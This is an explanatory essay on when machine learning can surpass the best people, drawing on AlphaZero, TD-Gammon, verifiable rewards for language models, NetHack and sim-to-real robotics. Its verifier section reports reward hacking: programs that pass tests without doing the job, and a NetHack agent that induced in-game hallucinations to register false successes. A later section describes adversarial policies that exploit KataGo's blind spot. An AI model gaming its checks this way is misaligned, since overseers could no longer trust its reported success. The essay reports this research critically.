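# Superhuman Performance in Machine Learning: Simulators, Objective Signals and the Limits of Human-Level Heuristics

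## The argument and the terms it uses

A machine-learning system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best people on a stated measure and under stated conditions. Chess programs became superhuman in the years after 1997, and poker and Go programs followed in the 2010s. People disagree about whether the same methods can produce superhuman systems outside games. One common answer is that they can only do so where someone can build an accurate simulation of the task, which would rule out most work that depends on other people's behaviour.

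Go shows what the methods can do when the conditions are right. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that studied no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, then played millions of games against itself, all under the rules of real Go, adjusting after each one to what had led to a win. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that it then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

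By contrast, a program that plans the negotiation of a supply contract cannot simulate the buyer, who has her own budget, boss and other offers. It can read about negotiation and bargain with a copy of itself, but it can only learn how she would respond to a five per cent price increase by asking her for one, and it can only do that once.

### Terms

A *policy* is a rule, learned or hand-written, that maps a situation to an action. A chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move. A *heuristic* is a rule of judgement that works often enough to be useful but isn't guaranteed to work. For example, chess players count a rook as worth five pawns. The rules of chess don't assign that value, and a rook's usefulness varies greatly with the position, as Isaac King pointed out in a comment at the newsletter Understanding AI.

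A *simulator* is a program that computes the result of an action, so that a learner can try actions without taking them in the world. For Go, a program that applies the rules is a complete simulator. Waymo, the robotaxi company, built a much larger and less exact one for city streets. An *objective signal* is a score that depends on what happens, not on anyone's opinion of the action. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Even an excellent grandmaster's score for the elegance of a move would not be an objective signal.

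*Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce people's actions or labels. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned from millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. DeepMind used it in 2013 to train a program on seven Atari video games, three of which it learned to play at expert level. In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning, the model's opponents are copies of itself, as they were for AlphaGo Zero.

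### The premises

With those terms the argument is short:

1. Given an accurate simulator and an objective score, a learner can practise until it passes the best people.
2. A learner that copies people, or that people score, stays near human level.
3. Nobody has an accurate simulator of human behaviour.
4. Many important tasks depend on human behaviour.

Therefore, on those tasks, machines stay near human level.

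As stated, the argument has a gap. Premise 1 gives one sufficient way to surpass human performance, and the lack of a simulator rules out only that way. Premise 2 rules out copying people and pleasing human judges. The conclusion follows only if there is no other way, so the argument depends on an unstated premise that only a simulator can supply objective signals in quantity.

People who make the argument seldom state this, and it is far from obvious. Ordinary life constantly produces objective signals. Elections have winners, borrowers repay or default, and shoppers buy or leave. A learner could train on those outcomes without a simulator if there were enough of them and they came quickly enough. Much of the disagreement concerns the phrase "in quantity". A Go program can finish one game and start the next at once, while a company may wait years to learn whether a merger was a mistake,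 and then has only one result to learn from.

A separate argument for the same conclusion, often confused with this one, is that people are already close to the best possible performance at predicting and handling other people, because the remaining errors are due to chance. If so, even a perfect simulator would not help much. The simulator argument is compatible with plenty of room above human level. Its claim is only that machines have no way to get there, so evidence against one argument may not affect the other. In a review of research on human expertise, Kaj Sotala accepted that prediction has real limits but still expected AI to have substantial room for improvement.

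### Hidden information is not the obstacle

Early versions of the argument identified different difficulties. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results had come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, likewise saw a huge difference between a true model of an environment and an estimated one. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, instead stressed that most strategic interactions between people involve hidden information, whereas chess players can see the whole board.

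Brown's own work suggests that the method can work despite hidden information. In January 2017 Libratus, the program he wrote with his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, outplayed four professionals at two-player no-limit poker and finished a 20-day competition $1.7 million ahead. Neither side could see the other's cards, but everyone knew what was in the deck, so a program could deal itself as many practice hands as it liked. In a negotiation, a program has no comparable way to generate the lowest price that a particular seller would accept, because there is no exact account of how that price arises.

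The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, went through much the same correction in public. In November 2023 he argued that chess is a misleading guide to AI because it is deterministic and has no hidden information, which lets a program look many moves ahead. Readers objected that this did not fit what programs had done in Go and StarCraft. King added that the real world also follows fixed rules, the laws of physics, so in principle one could simulate it and train a neural network on the results. Lee answered in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, which appeared around the start of January 2024.

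### Winning the real game

Lee concedes much to King. He writes that a simulator need not be perfect, only good enough for the skills learned in it to carry over. OpenAI managed that, with caveats, for a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, but Lee has doubts about harder tasks. "Accurate" in premises 1 and 3 is best read as accurate enough for skills to carry over.

Simulation is difficult partly because of limited computing power. Nobody can simulate one human brain, let alone a city of them, yet the driving simulator that is Lee's main worked example has to include a police officer directing traffic. Missing facts are a deeper problem, because more computing power can't supply them. Lee imagines Xi Jinping asking an AI system for the best way to invade Taiwan. The simulation would need data on where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons its allies have kept secret, how morale stands on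 both sides and whether the American public would favour intervening. No system can deduce these facts from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to collect them. Lee sees the same problem in running a company or negotiating a contract, where much of the work is predicting what others will do.

He uses the rocket example to show that the problem remains even when the task is purely physical. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so a simulator's designers must decide what to leave out, and they will tend to leave out failures they have not thought of. For example, fuel might slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or someone might order a part that cannot withstand the temperature. A team that understood such failures well enough to simulate them could probably avoid them.

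The essay therefore distinguishes playing a game on a computer from simulating a physical task. A program that wins at Go on a digital board has won the real game, but a program that drives a simulated car or launches a simulated rocket has solved a different problem from the real one, and in Lee's view probably a much easier one. More practice makes the program better at the simulated problem, but past some point it may not make it better at the real one.

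Lee and King had already argued over this in the comments at Understanding AI. Lee held that only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were right, and that a supplier may send a part that does not match its specification. King replied that engineers use past data and good models to get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without putting up prototypes and watching them collapse. He asked why planning could not eliminate physical tests if it could reduce them to one. He also argued that an AI system able to act in the world could inspect a supplier's parts or make its own. In a later comment there, a reader who is apparently King accepted that simulations will always need outside data. He attributed the remaining disagreement to how far a very capable system could improve on today's simulations.

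King is right that a good simulator can sometimes replace fresh trials, but skyscrapers are a favourable case. Steel behaves much the same from one building to the next, while a negotiator who has heard about your last deal may behave quite differently from the person you made it with, which supports Lee. Lee's appeal to brains is weaker, because a simulator of behaviour only has to predict what people would do, without modelling how their neurons produce that behaviour. Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on how accurately models predict behaviour, which researchers can measure.

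Lee also addresses the hidden premise. He accepts that machines could learn from real outcomes, but says they would have to gather them by the same slow and laborious methods as everyone else, such as driving physical cars and launching physical rockets. This claim about speed and cost will hold for some tasks, such as launching rockets, but not for others, such as showing a million shoppers two versions of a web page.

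### Better than whom?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that "super-human performance" is a vague term, so the conclusion that machines "stay near human level" is vague too. On benchmarks, "superhuman" often has a weak meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, describes language models as "superhuman" on many benchmarks because they exceed average human accuracy.

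Even the human average depends on who calculated it and how. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, found that some benchmarks average the scores of several judges, some take the judges' majority vote and others use the agreement between annotators. Some add an expert ceiling, typically by testing researchers who helped create the dataset. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the average voter, so a model that is "superhuman" compared with the average score can still fall short of the majority vote.

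The result of a comparison with experts also depends on who is in the comparison group. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely credited in 2023 with a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing reported a re-analysis that put it in the 69th percentile overall, and in the 48th among people who passed. Driving has a better measure, crashes per mile, but the comparison group still matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Human drivers include drunk and drowsy people, so this finding doesn't show how the cars compare with the best drivers.

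Beating the best person who is looking for a program's weaknesses is a higher standard than beating the best person. A forum note, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, describes a StarCraft II program that beat Serral, then a top player, in a best-of-five match but still lost to a person who exploited its weaknesses. According to the note, even exploiting weaknesses no longer works against chess programs.

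Whether a system counts as superhuman depends as much on the measure as on the opponent. *superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of a hypothetical system that is superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars but subhuman at getting them to join a monastery, so "superhuman at persuasion" would not describe it.

The simulator argument is about the best people, so a machine that beats the average person, or is merely fast, is not a counterexample. In the comments at Understanding AI, one reader told Lee that an AI system that levelled off around human ability, but ran hundreds of times faster and never tired, would still look like a super-genius. That may well be true, and it would matter a great deal in practice, but the argument concerns how good the decisions are, not how many a machine can make.

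### When nobody can score the answer

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, raises a problem that affects any test of the argument. He imagines someone in 1970 tracking the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, then failed in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Nobody noticed a problem in chess because programs could be judged by the results of their games.

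Superhuman performance is harder to verify in medicine. Suppose a model finds cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see any. Judged against radiologists' labels, the model has made a mistake. The patient may fall ill a year later, which would show that the model was right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to verify, because doctors will refuse to give a drug they consider wrong for the patient, so there will be no outcome to show whether the recommendation was right.

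This makes the argument's conclusion hard to refute where it is supposed to apply. If doctors' opinions are the only standard, the best score a machine can get is full agreement with doctors, and a machine that is better than the doctors scores worse. The fact that no machine has been shown to beat people at the task is then weak evidence that none can, and no evidence that one does. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) similarly found no real evidence either that the language models of its day were superhuman or that people were still better.

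*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) partly solves Manheim's problem. It shows how to use two bounds to establish that a model beats the average annotator when nobody has the correct answers.

The first is a ceiling on the people. Assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two annotators then agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, the rate of agreement is at least the square of the average accuracy, so

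average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators).

The second is a lower bound on the model's accuracy. It assumes that when the annotators' combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the error. The model's true accuracy is then at least the rate at which it matches the combined label. In an invented example, a large pool of annotators agree with one another 81% of the time, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. A model that matches their majority vote 93% of the time is at least 93% accurate, which is better than their average. With a finite sample, the result holds with a probability that can be calculated. Xu and colleagues applied the test to sentiment classification and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that some existing models were probably more accurate than the average annotator.

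The average annotator is a low standard for comparison, and the method does not cover Manheim's harder cases. If every radiologist misses the same tumour, they all agree that the scan is clear. Their agreement raises the upper bound on human accuracy, and a model that correctly identifies the tumour has its own lower bound reduced because it disagrees with them. The method is therefore less able to detect a model's advantage the more that advantage comes from seeing what all the experts miss.

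## How an exact simulator and an exact score take a learner past people

A program can determine who won a game of Go by scoring the final board under the rules, so no person has to judge the result. The way AlphaGo Zero learned from these results shows why premise 1 is plausible and which of its conditions other tasks may not meet.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn in almost the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes a board position and returns two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are noise. Training then repeats these steps:

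1. The network gives each legal move in the current position a probability.
2. A search plays out lines of moves from that position under the exact rules. At every step, a line follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier lines found after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the average for every move on the way there.
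3. After 1,600 such lines, which took AlphaGo Zero about 0.4 seconds, the search converts its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. The program applies the rules to the final position to get the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to bring p closer to π and v closer to z in positions from the recorded games.
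6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 5 minimises one formula:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave little probability to moves that the search favoured. The third penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

The loop depends on π being better than p, and it usually is. The bonus U sends the search first to the moves that the network rates highly, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it. If a highly rated move keeps leading to bad positions, the search shifts to moves it has visited less.

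The search can improve on the network even while relying on the network's own estimates, because looking ahead exposes mistakes that a single evaluation misses, such as overlooking a capture three moves later. Near the end of a game, the search also reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network therefore first learns to value positions just before the end, and the search can then use those values to judge slightly earlier positions.

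The gains compound because a better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe each round's improvement as small, but the three-day run contained 4.9 million games. The learner also always has an opponent of about its own strength, because it plays a copy of itself. Games between badly mismatched players would teach it little about which plans are good, since almost any plan wins against a much weaker opponent and loses against a much stronger one.

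People supplied the rules, the network's design and some settings, but no judgements about moves. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. Both training targets, π and z, come from computation inside the game, so nothing in the formula pulls the learner back towards human play once it plays better than people.

The method also works for games other than Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost the same settings. The chess version overtook Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, after four hours of training, and then lost none of the 100 games in a match against it. AlphaZero got a great deal of practice in those four hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised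 chips were generating games. Stockfish, which relied on decades of grandmasters' knowledge, examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 because its network directed the search to the more promising lines. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist had found heuristics that worked for Go, so there was no comparable body of rules to beat in that game.

### Why cheap trials overturn a habit

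Suppose a policy gives move A most of its probability, but A really wins 48% of games from this position and move B wins 56%. A learner plays n simulated games after each move and compares the win rates. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / n + 0.56 × 0.44 / n) ≈ 0.70 / √n.

With 100 games each, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true gap of 8 points is 1.1 standard errors and A would still come out ahead roughly one time in eight. With 1,600 games each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, so the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and A would come out ahead about three times in a million.

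Smaller advantages take far more games to detect. For a difference of one percentage point in win rate between two moves to reach two standard errors, each move needs about 20,000 games. A simulator can easily play that many, but a professional may not meet the same position that often in her career, and she meets it against different opponents, on good days and bad ones. Players can therefore keep a slightly wrong habit for generations without seeing clear evidence against it.

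AlphaZero's search is more efficient than this example, because it uses most of its trials on promising moves and estimates the value of a position instead of playing every line to the end. Backgammon is a closer match. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that learned the game by playing both sides. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. The first games, with random moves, could last thousands of turns.

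For about thirty years, almost every backgammon expert had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one checker to a valuable point where the opponent has a good chance of hitting it. In 1992 a magazine article printed TD-Gammon's rollouts, in which each candidate position is played to the end thousands of times with different dice. Separating the two rearmost checkers did better than slotting in these rollouts. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from competition.

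Overall, TD-Gammon seems to have been about level with the best backgammon players, though it was superhuman at parts of the game. It lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series to the reigning champion by eight points, according to the *TD-Gammon* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, told Tesauro that the program's positional judgement was far better than his own but that people could still outplay it in some technical positions.

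TD-Gammon had more human help than AlphaZero later did. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. To get well past Neurogammon, Tesauro added the features he had designed by hand for that program, such as measures of a blockade's strength.

Tesauro warned that financial trading might offer only a fixed amount of historical data, a limit that later critics also stressed. A simulated game can generate unlimited experience, so he advised researchers to begin with tasks they could simulate.

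### Moves that people had ruled out

The best-known case of a program going against human judgement is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which AlphaGo won. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go teachers say to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalled that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

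This version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. According to the professional Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, it put the chance of a person choosing the move at one in ten thousand. It played the move anyway because self-play and search gave it separate evidence about winning. People can find such moves too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

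AlphaGo Zero's training shows the same thing happening gradually. Go players learn *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, which professionals have refined over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discovered several common joseki on its own, played them often for a while, and then moved on to previously unknown variations. The sequence it played most often 47 hours into training is also common among professionals, but it later dropped that sequence for a new version. It also learned in a different order from people, picking up "ladders", chases across the board that beginners meet in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

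These discoveries were useful to people, which is evidence that they weren't quirks of one program. According to Silver, top players now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki. In poker, Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of only $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because weak players made them for no good reason. Noam Brown told an interviewer that these bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

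AlphaGo Zero's policy also differs from human play on average. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it.

### How much strength comes from searching during play

The simulator supplies practice during training and lets the finished program try out moves before choosing one. Silver and colleagues measured how much this lookahead helps by testing AlphaGo Zero's network without it, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability. The table gives Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

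| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but without search it would have been a clear underdog. Its network alone was still very strong, at about the level of an earlier program that had beaten a professional 5–0, because it had trained on targets produced by search. It went from that level to far beyond human play by trying moves in an exact simulator during each game.

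This matters outside games. A negotiator can't take a sentence back and try another, so even with an excellent policy she would be in the position of the network alone.

### Proof checkers and test suites

A proof checker can provide an exact simulator and an exact score for mathematics, as the rules do for Go. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. After each step of a proof, Lean computes exactly which statements remain to be proved. When none remain, the proof is correct, regardless of what mathematicians think of its style.

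*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean. A network proposes proof steps, a tree search tries them in Lean, and training makes the network more likely to propose steps from the proofs that the search completes.

A system learning mathematics has no opponent that improves at the same pace, so the team needed another source of suitably hard problems. They used a language model to turn about a million written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated problem gives the system a statement to prove or refute, and Lean still checks the attempt correctly. For each of the hardest problems, the system generated variants and trained on them before trying the problem again.

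At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the one that the fewest contestants solved. A second DeepMind program solved a geometry problem. Together they earned a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. The result wasn't superhuman, because the best students scored higher, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days.

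Language models now learn through a simpler version of the same idea, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many answers to one problem. A verifier checks each final answer against the known correct one or, for code, runs tests. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method raised one model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, using no examples of human reasoning at that stage of training.

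Progress since then has been fast where programs can check the result. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language, although a few students solved all six. In programming, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its agent beat all 804 human participants in a contest to write the best-scoring program for an optimisation problem, spending about $1,300 on computing. These results support premise 1 less clearly than AlphaZero's do, because the models began with an enormous amount of human text, and a contest result doesn't show how much they learned from that text and how much from the verifier.

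Verifiers also differ in how exact they are. Lean checks every step of a proof. Comparing final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked, so a lucky guess earns full reward. A test suite checks only the cases its writers included, and training can produce programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Dharna and colleagues collect many examples of learners that satisfied an objective as written without doing what it was meant to achieve. In one, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game, which let it register a success it hadn't achieved.

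### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards give a language model new abilities or only make it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the sceptical case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before this training, on a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then

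pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose to the hundreds, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated the model on solutions it could already produce and had caused it to lose some others.

Both results can hold, as a hypothetical case shows. A base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, so average success on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

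One of the two main replies comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that when base models solved mathematics problems only after many attempts, many of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent exam problems, even at large k (many attempts per problem). This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code, where guessing rarely produces a program that passes its tests.

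Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, blame short training. They trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and took measures to stop it settling too early on one kind of answer. The base model failed some logic puzzles however many attempts it made, but the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were smaller on tasks where the base model was already good, which fits Yue's account.

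Whether a base model "could already do" a task depends on how many attempts it gets. A player who chooses Go moves at random has some chance of playing a perfect game, but AlphaGo Zero's training clearly did more than bring out what the random player knew. The sceptical result is persuasive because the base model needed only a few hundred attempts. It describes the training runs of early 2025 fairly well, but *ProRL* is good evidence that it doesn't always hold.

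Every game of Go has a winner, so even a game between two very weak players produces a training signal. In mathematics, by contrast, a model may fail a problem on every attempt, in which case every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. An exact verifier helps only when the learner sometimes succeeds, or when someone supplies easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

### NetHack: a simulator and a score, but slow progress

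NetHack is a useful test of premise 1 because it meets all of the premise's conditions. In this text-based computer game, the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and brings it back to the surface. The program is its own perfect simulator, it runs fast, and a win is unambiguous. Yet in a NetHack competition at a machine-learning conference in 2021, hand-written programs outscored learned ones, and none finished the game. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, found that they made no meaningful progress in NetHack either. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked.

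Several features of the game leave the learner with few useful signals. A successful game takes tens or hundreds of thousands of turns, and one mistake can end it for good. The program generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising a route doesn't help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a success or failure, when an action in one area may have consequences much later and far away. A learner that starts from random moves will almost never win, so researchers train it on the points the game awards along the way. Those points are also exact, but an agent can collect them without getting much closer to winning.

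In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models 78 ready-made skills, such as "explore" and "fight", each a short program that carries out many keystrokes. GPT-5 then reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, up from 3% when it chose single keystrokes, but it was still far from finishing the game. When the team trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, the average gain in depth was 7.2 times larger with skills than with keystrokes. The simulator and score were the same in both cases, so the larger gain came from human knowledge about how to divide up the task, a kind of knowledge AlphaZero had not needed.

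*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest NetHack scores among these studies. Its agent records everything that happens and writes code to search the record. The score is the share of human games that were eventually won after reaching a similar depth and experience. The agent's best single game scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best published earlier. When it could play the same dungeon five times and consult its records, its best game scored 40.8%. Both of the agent's scores are best cases rather than win rates, and expert players win NetHack regularly.

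A system that can't learn much from practice also gains little from having a game to practise on. Epoch AI, a research institute, had leading 2026 models play a card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Playing with notes differs from the AlphaZero loop, which changes the network after every batch of games, so this result shows a limit of today's language models more than a limit of premise 1.

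Reinforcement learning from scratch does especially badly when trials are few. *Reason to Play* (2026) gave several kinds of learner 1,600 steps in unfamiliar video games. Two standard reinforcement learners rarely got beyond the first or second level. Language models trained to reason reached four to six levels, about as fast as people. AlphaZero's way of learning is also inefficient, but it is practical when a fast simulator can supply the many games it needs.

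A capable system can sometimes write its own simulator. Fox and colleagues also tested their agent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent wrote a program that reproduced the rules as it understood them. It then replayed its recorded moves through the program and corrected a rule where the predicted board didn't match the real one. This method works because the rules are simple and never change.

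So premise 1 needs a third condition besides the simulator and the score. The learner must be able to get informative results from where it starts, whether through an equally matched opponent, a supply of easier problems or existing knowledge of the task.

### Weaknesses that self-play does not find

Even in Go, where all three conditions hold, self-play left a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available program that learned by a version of the AlphaZero loop and plays well above the best professionals. They froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker needed less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

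The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by letting it surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo treats ring-shaped groups as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during play.

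Self-play had missed the weakness because both sides shared it. If neither player knows how to attack a ring, leaving one exposed doesn't lose games, so the mistake never shows up in z. Tesauro had warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program that trains against itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that looks sound within that range. Earlier researchers had found such cases in checkers and Go. Tesauro thought TD-Gammon had avoided the problem partly because the dice kept leading it to unfamiliar positions.

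KataGo had not practised against the attacker's style of play. The simulator wasn't at fault, since the attacker learned its method under the same exact rules. KataGo beats professionals but fails the stricter test of an opponent that looks for its flaws. Adding the attacker's games to the training data helped against the original attack. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other defences, and newly trained attackers beat all three.

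## What an inaccurate simulator teaches

KataGo still had a blind spot after training under the exact rules of Go. Simulators of physical tasks are inexact, because they simplify friction, motors and much else. A robot policy trained in such a simulator usually performs worse in the real world, and roboticists call this drop in performance the *sim-to-real gap*.

*PACE* (2025) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to return table tennis balls, then tested it in the real world. A machine served it 31 balls, all within the range it had trained on. The robot hit 29 but made only 19 valid returns. One cause was its ankle, whose linkage differs from the simulated one. A small error at the ankle becomes a large one at the racket. The simulator also left out some of the motors' behaviour and reproduced contact imperfectly.

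An inaccurate simulator's errors add up over a long sequence of actions, and training steers the learner towards situations where those errors make its actions look better than they are.

### How small errors add up

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's *simulation lemma* bounds the effect of the accumulated errors. Suppose a learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount γ, slightly below 1, makes each reward count for γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards, so it is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

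Now suppose that in every situation, and for every action, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are within ε of the real ones in *total variation*. This means that no possible outcome, or set of outcomes, has a simulated probability more than ε away from its real one. Then for any policy,

|value in the simulator − value in the world| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. If ε = 0.001, the simulated value can be wrong by up to 9.9. If ε = 0.01, the error can reach 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

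The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a longer task has more steps at which the world can depart from the simulation, and each departure can reduce the reward from more future steps. With γ = 0.99, each factor is about 100.

The lemma also limits how much worse a policy chosen in the simulator can be than the best policy. At ε = 0.001, the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to 9.9 and underestimate the best policy's value by as much, so the chosen policy is at most 19.8 worse.

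In some tasks, the error comes close to the limit. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 at every step and never break in the simulator, giving it a simulated value of 100. If the real robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking for good at each step, its value is about 91. The simulator then overestimates the value by about 9, close to the limit of 9.9. If the chance of breaking is one in a hundred, the real value is only about 50.

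The total error is often smaller in practice, because most errors don't cause permanent breakdowns. If a stumbling robot can recover, the situations it might land in may differ in value by at most 2 instead of 100. The same reasoning then limits the total error to about 2, even with ε = 0.01. Simulator errors can also cancel out, and a policy that observes the real situation before each action can correct for unexpected results of the previous one. For example, a table tennis robot keeps measuring the ball as it approaches, and the whole stroke takes about a second, so errors have little time to build up.

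The lemma is more demanding than it looks, though, because the error must stay below ε everywhere the policy might go. Engineers can only measure a simulator's error in situations they have recorded, and a learner may encounter others.

### More practice at the wrong task

More trials in an inaccurate simulator can make the learner's choice worse, whereas in an exact one they reveal smaller advantages, as in the earlier comparison of two Go moves. Suppose a real robot succeeds in picking up a part 50% of the time with grip A and 46% of the time with grip B. The simulator gives the correct rate for A, but it has too much friction, so B works 54% of the time there.

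If the learner tries each grip 100 times in the simulator, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, and the learner picks the better grip by chance a little more than a quarter of the time. After 10,000 tries of each, the standard error is 0.7 points and the learner almost always picks B, because the extra trials reduce random error but don't correct the simulator's error.

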